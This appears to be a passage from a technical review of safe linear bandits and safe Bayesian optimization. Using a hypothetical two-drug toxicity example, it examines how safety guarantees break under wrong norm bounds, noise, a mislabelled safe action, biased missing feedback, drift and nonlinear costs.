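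Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaced the proven confidence width with a heuristic and so lost the guarantee. The heuristic is usually a constant β_t, such as 2 (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*). In their simulations, the algorithm stayed safe with a proven width and a correct norm bound, but had significant violations when the norm bound was too low.

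A very high bound isn't a good solution either, because it can make the learner too conservative (*PACSBO*, 2024). Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive the norm bound from what they know about a system. The linear case is easier because S is the highest cost that any action of length 1 could have, which a clinic may be able to bound from earlier trials.

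Two other approaches don't require a known bound on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues base safety on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change, and a bound on the noise. For a linear cost, the Lipschitz constant is again the length of μ*, so this doesn't help the clinic. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately over-estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. The linear problem still needs some prior assumption about the size of μ*, because without one even a tiny first step could be unsafe.

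### Noise that is larger than assumed

If σ is too low, the ellipsoid is too small. Suppose the clinic assumes σ = 0.1, but the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. After the 1,000 plays on the circle, the ellipsoid has about a 1.3% chance of missing μ* in that round alone, which already exceeds the δ = 1% allowed for the whole run. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance would still be negligible. The allowance for the penalty bias is mostly unused by then, and it covers much of the extra noise. A smaller penalty λ would give less protection.

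If the confidence set doesn't contain μ*, the learner violates the constraint only when the error makes an unsafe action look safe and the learner chooses that action.

If the noise has heavy tails, no value of σ is correct. Least squares doesn't give outliers less weight, so one bad measurement can badly distort the estimate early on. Suppose the learner has played (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) five times each, and someone records one toxicity score 5 units too low. This lowers the estimated toxicity per unit of the affected drug by 1.1, which is more than the true value. After 1,000 rounds, the same error would lower the estimate by only 0.025.

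*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) handles heavy-tailed noise together with a limited total amount of corrupted data. It estimates only rewards and has no safety limit. A similar estimator could replace least squares in the cost test, but the test would need a confidence width valid for the new estimator in every round.

### A safe action that isn't safe

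If the true cost of x0 is above the limit, the learner breaks the limit whenever it plays x0. Whether it ever detects this depends on the algorithm. Suppose the clinic gives LC-LUCB a cost of 0.36 for (0.45, 0), but the true cost is 0.42. LC-LUCB uses the stated cost in place of an estimate along x0, so (0.45, 0) stays in the certified set even if thousands of measurements average 0.42. The error also distorts its estimates for drug B.

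If x0 is unsafe, the version of LC-LUCB for an unknown margin is less exposed, because it tries other actions only once its measurements show that x0 is below the limit. It would therefore almost never try them. But it keeps playing x0, so the clinic would need a rule for stopping once the data show that x0 is unsafe.

More general methods have the same weakness. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, start with a class of possible cost functions and remove every function that would make any of the actions assumed to be safe unsafe. If one of those actions is in fact unsafe, this step removes the true cost function, and later data can't restore it.

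### Missing and partial cost feedback

If cost measurements go missing at random, the learner can skip those updates. It learns more slowly, but its certified set remains valid. The guarantee can fail when the cost itself affects whether it is recorded. Suppose toxicity is the cost, and patients whose toxicity exceeds 0.5 drop out before the clinic can record it. For an action with an expected toxicity of 0.4, 16% of the measurements are lost and the rest average 0.37. More data don't remove this bias, so once the confidence width is small enough, the learner chooses actions whose expected toxicity exceeds the safety limit.

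*Stochastic Linear Bandits with Unknown Safety Constraints and Local Feedback* (Varma, Lale and Anandkumar, 2023) studies a more orderly kind of missing feedback. Each of M constraints has its own region of the action set, and the learner gets noisy feedback on a constraint only when it chooses an action in that constraint's region. For example, a clinic might test kidney function only in patients who receive a large increase in drug A.

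The learner may have no reason to enter a region where it needs data, so Varma and colleagues add an extra exploration incentive to both UCB and Thompson sampling. The incentive is designed to favour safe actions with high rewards while making the learner explore the relevant regions enough to find the best safe action. They obtain regret of order √(MT), up to logarithmic factors, with no violations, and the constraints may be affine (linear plus a constant) or nonlinear. They also tested the algorithms on a real credit dataset.

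Sridharan and Yoo consider even less informative feedback. In each round, the learner sees only the name of one of m constraints, drawn at random with higher-valued constraints more likely to appear. They show that this feedback can be enough for safe learning.

### Costs that drift

All the confidence widths assume that μ* stays the same. Patients may differ from round to round, as long as the action vectors describe the relevant differences and the same μ* applies to everyone. If μ* changes, old data become misleading, and an action that once passed the cost test may no longer be safe.

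Suppose the learner has played close to x* for 10,000 rounds, and drug B's toxicity per unit then falls from 0.6 to 0.5. x* relies on cutting drug B to offset the toxicity of drug A, and each unit cut now offsets less. The toxicity of x* therefore rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and that of the learner's current action rises to about 0.43. Least squares weights old and new rounds equally, so after another 10,000 rounds in the same direction, the estimate has moved only halfway to the new value and the learner is still slightly above the limit.

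The learner could use only recent measurements, but the clinic would then have to know how fast μ* can change and increase the confidence width to allow for that change. The width would also stop shrinking. If the drift never ended, the learner would have to stay a fixed distance below the limit, and its regret would grow linearly.

Little has been published on this problem for linear bandits with a limit on every action. The closest work is *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024), where each decision must be safe with high probability even though the unknown reward and several unknown constraints can change over time. It assumes a finite set of decisions and uses a Gaussian process to model how the reward and constraints vary across decisions and time.

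### Costs that aren't linear

The learner certifies long steps using measurements of short ones, so it depends on costs being linear far from its data. Suppose drug B partly protects patients against drug A, and the true cost is

0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 0.3x₁x₂.

Raising A and cutting B together now adds toxicity that neither change causes alone. If the learner alternates between (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), the product x₁x₂ is zero in every round, so the data fit a linear model perfectly. After 10,000 rounds the learner certifies 88% of the way to x*, as before, but the true cost there is 0.45. The learner could not have detected this from its data, and a smaller δ would hardly have helped.

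If the interaction had the opposite sign, the learner would overestimate how unsafe these actions are and would still satisfy the constraint. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes the same point about controlling systems with uncertain dynamics. The model doesn't have to include the true dynamics, as long as its worst case is at least as bad as what the true dynamics produce.

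*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) defines two ways a reward model can be wrong. Under uniform misspecification, the model is off by at most ε everywhere. The interaction above is such an error, with ε = 0.15. Under gap-adjusted misspecification, the error can be larger for actions with poor rewards but must be zero at the best action. There seems to be no published equivalent for costs when every action must stay within a limit. Such a condition would have to keep the model accurate near the safety limit, regardless of where the rewards are highest.

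For uniform errors, a standard regression argument gives a valid but expensive repair. The cost test becomes

⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + (β_t + ε√(t − 1)) √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x) + ε ≤ τ.

The √(t − 1) term appears because the errors in different rounds may all point the same way, so they don't average out like noise. With the same alternating measurements, the learner could never certify more than about 81% of the way to x* if ε = 0.02, or 27% if ε = 0.15.

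A clinic that suspects an interaction can add x₁x₂ to the action vector as a third coordinate, which makes the cost linear again. The learner's confidence width then stays large for actions that combine both changes until it has tried some. The certified actions are safe if S also covers the new coefficient. But halving both doses divides the third coordinate by four instead of two, so the new action set isn't star-convex and the regret proofs no longer apply.

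### General classes of cost functions

For more general functions, the eluder dimension replaces the dimension d. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each action, some two functions in the class agree closely on all the earlier actions but differ noticeably on that one. It is of order d for linear functions, up to a logarithmic factor, and less than the number of functions for a finite class.

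Dragazis and Pacchiano use this measure to extend their limit on the measured cost to nonlinear models. The cost at full dose can be any bounded function of the patient's measurements, provided it belongs to a class that the learner knows. Regret is of order

√(E_r ρ_r T) + √(E_c ρ_c T)/τ,

where E_r and E_c are the eluder dimensions of the reward and cost classes, and ρ_r and ρ_c are the squared radii of the confidence sets. The dose–response curve g must still be known, so the learner can always make a treatment safer by a known factor.

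Sridharan and Yoo drop that structure and ask when safe learning is possible. Their learner has noisy feedback on an unknown constraint and a set of actions known to be safe. Like ROFUL, it chooses a target from an optimistic set and then replaces it with an action from the certified set. They measure the loss caused by this replacement, minus a multiple of the learner's uncertainty about the constraint at the action it plays. Regret stays low if every replacement that causes a large loss also provides information about the constraint.

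If no way of replacing targets achieves this in the long run, no algorithm that keeps to the limit in every round can have sublinear regret. The proof constructs a set of safe actions that the learner can't leave. Even if it learns the exact cost of every action in the set, it can't establish that any action outside is safe, and every action inside loses at least a fixed amount of reward. This can happen even when the eluder dimension is small. For example, linear costs have a small eluder dimension, but the learner with τ = 0 described earlier can't leave the origin.

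The general result proves that suitable algorithms exist but does not always construct them. It also assumes that the learner sees the loss of every action after each round, while the clinic sees only the outcome of the treatment it gave.

Sridharan and Yoo give an explicit way to replace targets for generalised linear constraints, where a known increasing curve transforms the linear cost. This suits toxicity recorded as yes or no, because its probability often follows an S-shaped curve as the dose rises. The safe region still has a straight boundary, so the learner can scale a target back towards the origin as ROFUL does. The regret bound grows with the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest, because measurements from a flat part give little information about how far away the limit is.
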